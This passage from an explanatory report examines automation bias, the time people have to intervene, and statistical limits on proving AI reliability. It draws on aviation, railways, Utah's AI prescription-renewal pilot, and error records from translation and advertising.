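The rows aren't directly comparable. Qazi's 73.3% also includes the three cases with correct advice, so the effect of each wrong recommendation was probably larger than the table suggests. The 30% error rate in the mammogram test is far higher than anyone would accept in a real product. Rarer errors would do less harm overall, but they might be harder to catch because readers would have more reason to trust the suggestions.

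These results matter for safety calculations. Suppose a program is wrong once in 100 cases and an expert checks it. If the expert were right 82% of the time whatever the program suggested, about one error in 565 cases would get through. If the expert were right only 45.5% of the time after a wrong suggestion, as very experienced radiologists were, about one in 180 would. The program's errors make the expert more likely to err, so the two can fail together, like two computers running the same code.

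Pathologists were much harder to mislead in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). They judged whether more than 25% of the cells in a sample were tumour cells, then saw an AI estimate and could change their answers. In 560 assessments they did so 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and abandoning a correct answer in 38. Those 38 give an automation bias rate of about 7%, but this is a share of all assessments, including those where the advice was right and could not have misled anyone. Changes from a correct to an incorrect answer were no more common under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger.

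There are other reasons to doubt the most alarming figures. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks close to their real work. The radiologists are an exception, since reading mammograms was their real work, though their errors in the experiment harmed no patients.

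### When the supervisor gets out of practice

A supervisor who rarely does the job by hand may also become worse at it. Most of the evidence comes from fields other than prescribing, and no one seems to have made a comparable measurement of doctors who renew prescriptions with AI.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI, before and after their clinics introduced AI that highlights suspicious growths. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so a heavier workload or a change in patients could explain some of the decline.

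Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with less and less automation. Their hand-flying was mostly intact, even though they seldom practised it. They had more trouble recognising instrument failures and keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. This suggests that an hour of hand-flying in good weather, with every instrument working, may not exercise the skills that most need practice. The crew of Air France 447 needed above all to recognise what had failed.

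Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, predicted much of this in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial plants. She argued that designers automate because they consider people unreliable, but still leave people the tasks that designers can't automate. Those tasks are typically watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

People are bad at both monitoring an automated system and taking over from it, for reasons the automation itself creates. Attention drops after about half an hour of watching something that hardly changes. Manual skill fades without practice. An operator who takes over also needs time to work out what the process has been doing. If a computer was given the job because it decides better than a person, the person can't easily check its decisions. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems may need the most spending on training,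 because their operators get the least practice.

### What can make supervision better

Bainbridge proposed ways to improve human supervision, including better displays and regular practice. Later evidence supports some of them, though the gains are uneven.

Redesigning alerts probably has the best support. Paterno and colleagues (2009) compared two hospitals whose software drew on the same drug-interaction rules. One showed every alert the same way, while the other graded alerts by severity, blocked the worst combinations and showed the mildest as information only. Clinicians accepted 29% of interruptive alerts at the hospital that graded them and 10% at the other. For the most severe alerts, the figures were 100% and 34%. The 100% reflects the block rather than better judgement, and the hospitals may have differed in other ways, but clinicians at the hospital with graded alerts also paid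 more attention to moderate ones.

A model could also withhold advice when it is uncertain. In *Selective Prediction*, this brought clinicians' accuracy back up to 64%, close to the 66% they reached without AI. But when the model withheld advice, they missed 18% more diagnoses and 35% more treatments than they did without AI. They may have taken the lack of advice to mean that nothing was wrong, which would be an error of omission. A message such as "not assessed" might help, though the clinicians in this study knew that the model was withholding advice.

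According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, showing people the reasons behind a recommendation doesn't consistently reduce automation bias, and sometimes makes them trust wrong advice more.

Experience helps, as the very experienced radiologists showed. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists with more training had about a tenth of the odds of showing the bias, but the study included only 20 of them. General training in AI is a weaker remedy, since the physicians in Qazi's trial had already had it. It might work better to let people practise on cases where the system is wrong, as pilots practise handling engine failures in a simulator.

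Workload and accountability also affect whether people catch errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. A second controller at his desk before the Überlingen collision, or a head nurse in San Francisco with time for a question, might have prevented the harm without any change to the software.

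### How much time there is to intervene

These remedies work only if the supervisor has time to use them, and the three fields differ enormously in this respect.

| Situation | Time to intervene | What a person can realistically do |
|---|---|---|
| False speed command at Fort Totten | 48 seconds, less once the other train was in sight | Brake on seeing the obstacle |
| Collision-avoidance advisory | 20 to 40 seconds | Follow a trained response |
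| Loss of airspeed on Air France 447 | 46 seconds until the continuous stall warning | Hold a memorised nose angle and power, then diagnose |
| Suggested train order | Several minutes | Compare it with the current traffic and reject it |
| Hospital drug order | Minutes to hours before the first dose | Check the record and call the prescriber |
| Prescription renewal | Hours or days before the patient collects it | Read the record and question the patient |

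A person with only seconds to act can't usefully review a decision. The important choices come earlier, when engineers decide what the equipment does after a fault and airlines decide which responses pilots must memorize. A regulator that accepts "the pilot will intervene" as a safeguard should ask for tests in which ordinary crews face the fault unexpectedly, with all the alarms it would set off in a real flight.

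A train operator who is unsure can usually brake first and find out the reason later, provided there is enough track left.

In prescribing, a person can review each case, but the review costs money. Suppose a service handles 1,000 renewals a day. At three minutes each, review takes 50 hours, a day's work for about six physicians. At 20 seconds each, one physician could finish in under six hours but would have no time to open a laboratory result. Both arrangements satisfy a rule that requires physician review, so the rule means little unless it also covers how long a review takes and what information the reviewer sees.

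Reviewing a sample afterwards, as Utah plans for later phases, is cheaper but gives an individual patient almost no protection. If physicians check 10% of renewals and catch half the errors they see, they catch 5% of all errors. Sampling works much better against a repeated fault. If the program made the same mistake 200 times in a month, about 20 cases would be in the sample and the physicians would catch about ten, enough to show a pattern. But a patient on a blood thinner can bleed within days, before a monthly review would find the mistake.

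## Why error records from advertising and translation do not carry over

Learned models choose advertisements and translate text on an enormous scale, and most of their mistakes do little harm. That record is weak evidence that a similar model would be safe on a railway or in a clinic, where errors do far more harm and there is much less data for finding them.

### Consequential and low-consequence uses

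*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) divides the uses of machine learning into two types. Type A uses support decisions that can profoundly affect a person's life, such as a diagnosis, a loan or a prison sentence. Type B uses have minor consequences and run on a large scale, such as choosing the top story on a news site or deciding how much to compress a video.

The division follows from his definition of safety as reducing both the risk and the uncertainty of harmful events. Risk is the average harm when you know how likely each outcome is. Uncertainty means you don't know the probabilities, perhaps because the training data contain no patient like the one in front of you. A news site can train its model on billions of examples and measure the results over millions of clicks, so it has little uncertainty. A medical model may make only a few predictions, for patients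 who differ from those in its training data.

Developers usually train a model to minimise its average error:

average error = (error on case 1 + error on case 2 + … + error on case m) / m

An average error rate counts every case equally, so a model can score well overall while failing badly on a rare kind of patient. Varshney argues that if doctors will use a model on only a few patients, its largest error matters more than its average error.

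*On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) classes web advertising, spam filters and media recommendations as low-consequence. It contrasts them with software that controls machines and software that helps people make important decisions. Train protection and flight control software controls machines, and most prescribing software supports decisions.

### A million ads and a million control decisions

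With invented numbers, suppose an advertising system and a control system each make a million decisions.

| | Advertising | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 10,000 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 99% | 99.9999% |
| Cost of each wrong decision | 1 cent | $10 million |
| Total cost | $100 | $10 million |

The $10 million stands for one death and is roughly the value US agencies use when they weigh the cost of a safety rule. The control system makes one ten-thousandth as many errors but does 100,000 times as much damage.

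Even 99.9999% accuracy would be far too low for many control systems, because they make decisions so often. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, put the rate for a digital flight-control system at around ten inputs a second or more. At that rate, the computer makes a million decisions in about 28 hours of flight, so one fatal error per million would mean that each aircraft crashed about that often.

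The two NASA researchers also calculated that if such a system may fail in only one of a billion ten-hour flights, it can get no more than about one input in 360 trillion wrong. An advertising company has no reason to measure error rates anywhere near that low.

### What happens after an error

If no misplaced ad can cost more than a cent, the error rate gives a reliable upper limit on the total cost. In a control system, most of the expected harm may come from a few disasters, which probably don't appear in the data. The average harm so far can therefore look very low until the first accident.

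A website can show a better ad a second later, and a tourist who gets a strange menu translation can ask the waiter. But a patient who has a stroke after a wrong decision about a blood thinner may never fully recover.

Advertising companies also learn about their errors quickly, because people either click or don't. In prescribing, the harm may come months later and look like an effect of the patient's disease. A stroke in a patient with an irregular heartbeat could happen with or without the right medicine, so people may not suspect the prescription renewal. A plane crash is obvious, but the fault behind it may have had no noticeable effect on thousands of earlier flights.

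Independent errors tend to average out. If 10,000 misplaced ads reach 10,000 random people, each person loses almost nothing. Errors with a shared cause can fall on the same patients or on every aircraft of one type. They can also badly weaken a backup, because the same fault can affect both the main system and its backup.

Companies can also test ads on live users by showing one version to half of them and another to the rest, then keeping the version that gets more clicks. If the new version is worse, they lose a little revenue. A railway can't test a new braking program on half its trains this way, because a worse program could cause collisions.

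Medicine lies in between, because patients can agree to take part in a trial when doctors don't know which treatment is better. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing describes each of the state's agreements with AI companies as a controlled test. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement* (2026) with Doctronic requires the company to tell patients about the program and get their consent. The state can end the agreement at any time, for any reason. These conditions make the experiment much more acceptable, but they keep it small. Doctronic's first phase has 250 patients, and an advertising company can test a change on more people than that in an hour.

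### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a system has the same probability p of failing in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is

(1 − p)^n

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the answer is approximately

p = 3 / n

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who haven't yet seen a particular complication. The rule works well when there are more than about 30 cases.

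| Record without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 250 renewals | 1.2% |
| 500 consultations | 0.6% |
| 1,250 renewals | 0.24% |
| 3 billion flight hours | 1 in a billion hours |

Utah's physicians could therefore review 250 renewals, find no serious error, and still be unable to rule out a rate of 1.2%. At that rate, a program handling a hypothetical 100,000 renewals a year would make 1,200 serious errors annually. If the second phase also found no serious error, the total would rise to 1,250 reviewed cases and the bound would fall to 0.24%. These figures apply only to serious errors, since physicians did disagree with some of the program's recommendations.

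The 500 consultations come from Doctronic's own study of urgent care. In its proposal to the state, the company says its system produced no clinical hallucinations (invented medical statements). Even if that is right, the true rate could have been as high as one in 167.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that many patients return almost immediately to renew a second or third prescription. If the program misunderstands a patient's kidney problem once, it may do so each time. Statisticians allow for this with an effective number of trials:

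effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of renewals per patient and r measures how similar one patient's results are, from 0 to 1. With 250 renewals from 125 patients and r = 0.5, the effective number is 167, and the bound rises from 1.2% to 1.8%.

A clean record also applies only to the version of the program that was reviewed. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because reviewers had found some of its escalations too cautious. That might help patients, but the tuned program would approve cases that the old one escalated, and the earlier reviews contain no approvals of such cases. Michelle Mello of Stanford calls a related problem "scope creep", according to TechTarget. Once an organisation has accepted an AI tool, the vendor may be able to change it substantially with less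 scrutiny than the original version received.

One company also cannot rely on another's error record without showing that their programs and patients are similar. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists four pilots in October 2026, from Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI.

### When the rule is too pessimistic

The 3/n rule gives an upper bound on the failure rate, not a best estimate, so it can mislead people who use it to compare systems. Suppose an old system has handled 10,000 cases and a new one 250, both without a failure. Their bounds are 0.03% and 1.2%, so the new system looks 40 times as dangerous only because it has handled fewer cases.

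*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that adding several bounds together also compounds the pessimism. For example, if ten parts of a system have each passed 300 trials, the bound for each is 1%, and adding them gives 10%, but the 95% bound for the ten parts together is only about 1%. If the combined failure rate were really 10%, the chance of passing all those trials would be about one in ten trillion.

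*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) recommends using everything already known about the risk instead of relying on the bound alone. Suppose similar renewal programs had made one serious error in 2,000 cases. Adding a new program's 250 cases, none with a serious error, would give an estimate of one in 2,250, or about 0.04%.

The best argument for applying an error record from one field to another depends on the cases being alike. The record of another prescription renewal service with the same drugs and similar patients could be useful evidence. An advertising system's record doesn't help, even if it covers a billion well-placed ads, because choosing an ad doesn't involve finding out whether a patient has started to bleed.

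### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation regulators allow a catastrophic failure condition at most once in a billion flight hours on average. A manufacturer would need about three billion flight hours without a failure to demonstrate this by testing alone, about as many as all the world's airliners fly in 40 years.

Butler and Finelli use the stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. They calculate that a single test unit would run for an average of 1.1 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 units running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

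One way to estimate software reliability is to repair each fault as it appears and predict how much more reliable the software will become. In an earlier experiment, repairs to one program cut its failure rate from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target failure rate after 23 repairs. But the 23rd fault would be so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

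The other is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and to use the majority output. Suppose each version fails on one input in a million and runs once a second. If the failures are independent, the combined system fails about once in 100 million hours. If they aren't, it could fail as often as once in 100 hours. Knight and Leveson tested for independence with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. For very reliable software, longer tests may not show whether failures are independent, because shared failures could be too rare to appear even in a century.

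Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that make decisions rarely but that engineers can test quickly. If a system decides once a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days.

Prescription renewal comes closer to this exception than flight control does. Utah would need about 30,000 renewals without a serious error to show that the rate is below one in 10,000. At three minutes each, physicians could review them in 1,500 hours, which is less than a year's work for one person. Finding enough patients would be harder, and reviewers would miss errors that don't show in the record. But Utah could feasibly collect this evidence, so 250 cases looks like a low standard for reducing supervision.

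### What has to supply the rest

Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds is "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is more optimistic. He argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one useful case, though probably not in all, and that they can miss opportunities to reduce risk if they only follow a standard. The two views are compatible, since a meaningful figure can still fall far short of one in a billion.

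Data from aircraft in service cover weather, wear and human behaviour that no test team would think of. But 6,000 aircraft flying ten hours a day need about 137 years to accumulate three billion hours, and any change to the software weakens the case for counting the hours flown before it. Passengers also bear the risk while the data come in.

The work on collision-avoidance networks showed that a formal proof can cover inputs that tests would miss, but the proof guarantees only the stated property.

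A simple check on a complicated model's requests can make the model's safety target much easier to reach. Suppose a learned planner makes a dangerous request once in 1,000 hours, and a rule-based check wrongly accepts one dangerous request in a million. If the failures are unrelated, a dangerous request gets through once in a billion hours. Engineers can test the two parts separately. The planner has to run for 3,000 hours without making a dangerous request, and the check has to reject three million dangerous requests, which takes about eight hours at 100 a second.

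The assumption that the failures are unrelated is again the weak point, because the same wrong map data could cause errors in both the planner and the check.

It is riskier to use the model's own confidence to decide when a person should step in. That confidence is usually low when a case lies close to the boundary between two answers. Varshney warns that distance from the boundary means very little for combinations of features that were rare or absent in training, and he recommends always sending such cases to a person. That works for a prescription but not for a decision equipment must make within milliseconds, where the only practical fallback is an automatic safe response.

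### When translation is a medical instruction

Translation is high-stakes when the text tells patients what to do after leaving an emergency department. In *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026) tested the versions of ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate publicly available in September 2024. Physicians wrote four short sets of instructions, for abdominal pain, chest pain, a broken wrist and bleeding in pregnancy. The tools translated them into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese, and professional medical translators rated the results without knowing which tool had produced them.

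The average scores were close, at 3.79 out of 5 for ChatGPT-4, 3.60 for Copilot and 3.50 for Google Translate. But the translators found five potentially harmful errors in the output of Copilot and Google Translate, and none in ChatGPT-4's. Several involved medical abbreviations. Average scores do not show which texts could lead a patient to ignore a dangerous symptom.

ChatGPT-4's clean record covers only 12 translated texts. The 3/n approximation is too rough for so small a sample, but the exact calculation gives an upper bound of 22% on the error rate. The 12 texts were also translations of the same four originals, so they weren't fully independent. Newer tools may well do better, but showing this would take a much larger test.

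*Beyond translation*, a review, describes a 2025 study by Kong and colleagues in which ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate translated more than 90% of sentences correctly in Spanish and Chinese. For Russian the figures were about 89% and 80%, and up to 6% of the instruction sets contained potentially harmful errors. Accuracy per sentence can overstate the reliability of a whole set. If each sentence has a 90% chance of being right and the errors are independent, a six-sentence set has only a 53% chance of containing no mistakes. Most of those mistakes would probably be harmless, so severity needs to be measured separately.

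US federal rules require a healthcare provider that receives federal money to have a qualified human translator review a machine translation when accuracy is essential. The requirement depends on how the provider uses the text, so the same software needs no review when it translates a menu.

Utah's renewal pilot may combine both problems. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists multilingual support among the benefits people have informally reported to it. A chatbot that works in Vietnamese could help patients who now struggle to describe their side effects. It could also misinterpret a patient's report of bruising and renew a blood thinner. An error-free record in English would be poor evidence that the chatbot understands Vietnamese, so each language needs its own test.

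### A greeting, a job and a flat

In October 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker over a Facebook post, the newspaper *Haaretz* reported. He had posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer with the caption "good morning" in Arabic, which Facebook's software translated into Hebrew as "attack them". No Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest. The police questioned him for several hours, then released him.

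A friend who saw the same translation would probably have been puzzled or amused. The stakes were high because the police acted on it without checking the original. Even if Facebook had translated millions of other greetings correctly, that would not have made the arrest reasonable.

Advertising can also be more consequential than it looks. Varshney and Alemzadeh accept that seeing an ad for a worse-paid job instead of a better one might eventually lower a person's quality of life, but they do not view such a "delayed and only hypothetical consequence" as a safety issue.

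Later evidence makes the harm look less hypothetical. In 2019, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues bought job ads on Facebook and specified the same target audience for each. Ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male, while ads for supermarket cashier jobs reached one that was 85% female. Facebook's delivery system produced the difference by predicting who would respond.

In 2022 the US Department of Justice accused Meta, Facebook's owner, of discriminating in how it delivered housing ads. Meta settled, paid the maximum civil penalty of $115,054 and agreed to build a system to reduce the disparities.

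Suppose a skewed system withholds a job ad from a million women, and one in 10,000 would have been hired after seeing it. About 100 women then miss out on a job, though nobody can identify them. The harm is also hard to undo, because people don't know about ads they never saw. It is less severe than a train collision, and Varshney and Alemzadeh are right not to equate the two, but the low-consequence label is wrong.

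In one paper's model for approving loans in rural India, including the applicant's surname improved accuracy by a couple of percentage points. But surnames there indicate religion and caste, so the model became less fair. Removing the surname wasn't enough to make the model fair, because other information can be closely linked to surname. An ad system can likewise produce a skewed audience even when it hasn't been set up to consider sex or race.

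The stakes therefore depend on the use rather than the technology. An error record from translating holiday reviews is weak evidence about translating medical instructions, even though the software and the task are the same. Learned models can also have low-stakes uses on a railway or in a hospital, such as drafting a notice about a closed car park.

### Are people any better?

The usual reply is that a program should be compared with human error, not perfection. Oskowitz has called Doctronic's system "infinitely safer than a human doctor", according to Becker's Hospital Review. Human error is the right comparison, because refusing a program that makes fewer serious mistakes than the people it replaces would harm patients. But somebody still has to show that the program does make fewer serious mistakes.

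Utah's pilot measures how often the program agrees with physicians, so even a perfect score would not show that the program's decisions are right. A case counts against the program if it is right and the physician is wrong, and in its favour if both make the same mistake.

Doctronic's urgent-care study made a better comparison by having experts review the cases in which the program and the clinician gave different diagnoses. The experts judged the program superior in 36.1% of these cases, which is encouraging, but equal or worse in the rest. The sample was also too small to measure rare, serious mistakes.

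A convincing comparison would need:

- the same kinds of cases for the program and for people, including the difficult ones that the program now escalates
- independent judges who don't know which decisions came from the program
- a count of serious harm as well as of all errors
- the harm caused by delay or refusal, on both sides
- enough cases to detect a realistic difference.

The last requirement is hard to meet. Suppose physicians make a serious error in 0.2% of prescription renewals and a program would halve that rate. A randomised trial would need about 23,500 renewals in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

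Early claims about self-driving cars had the same problem. Varshney and Alemzadeh mention the first known death in more than 130 million miles of automated driving. American drivers at the time had roughly one death per 85 million miles, so the system looked safer. But with only one death recorded, the true rate could plausibly have been as high as one per 27 million miles, about three times the human rate.

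The comparison must also reflect what would happen without the machine. Wu and colleagues cite a finding that only 8% of patients who preferred another language received discharge instructions in it. Without an imperfect machine translation, many of the others would get their instructions in English. But a hospital that already has good translators could make its patients less safe by replacing those translators with a machine.

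Even if their average error rates were equal, a program might make all its mistakes with one drug, while the mistakes of many doctors would be spread across many drugs. That could be worse for patients who take that one drug, but the fault would be easier to fix once somebody found it.

### What can carry over

Experience in advertising and translation still helps show how learned models fail. The translation studies found problems with abbreviations and particular languages, so testers of a prescribing chatbot should try both. Facebook's job ads show that a system can treat groups differently even when its goal makes no reference to them. A dispatching program could likewise treat passengers on quiet lines differently.

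A tolerable error rate in one field doesn't carry over to another, because it depends on what society will accept in each. Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that what society accepts differs even between two forms of transport. Road traffic kills hundreds of thousands of people a year, while they put the figure for commercial aircraft in the tens. An airline that killed passengers at the rate of road traffic would soon go out of business.

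A failure in another field is also more informative than a success. If a language model misreads a dosage abbreviation in a translation test, developers have good reason to look for the same fault in a prescribing system built on that model. But a million holiday reviews translated without a reported error are almost no evidence that the model reads dosage abbreviations correctly.
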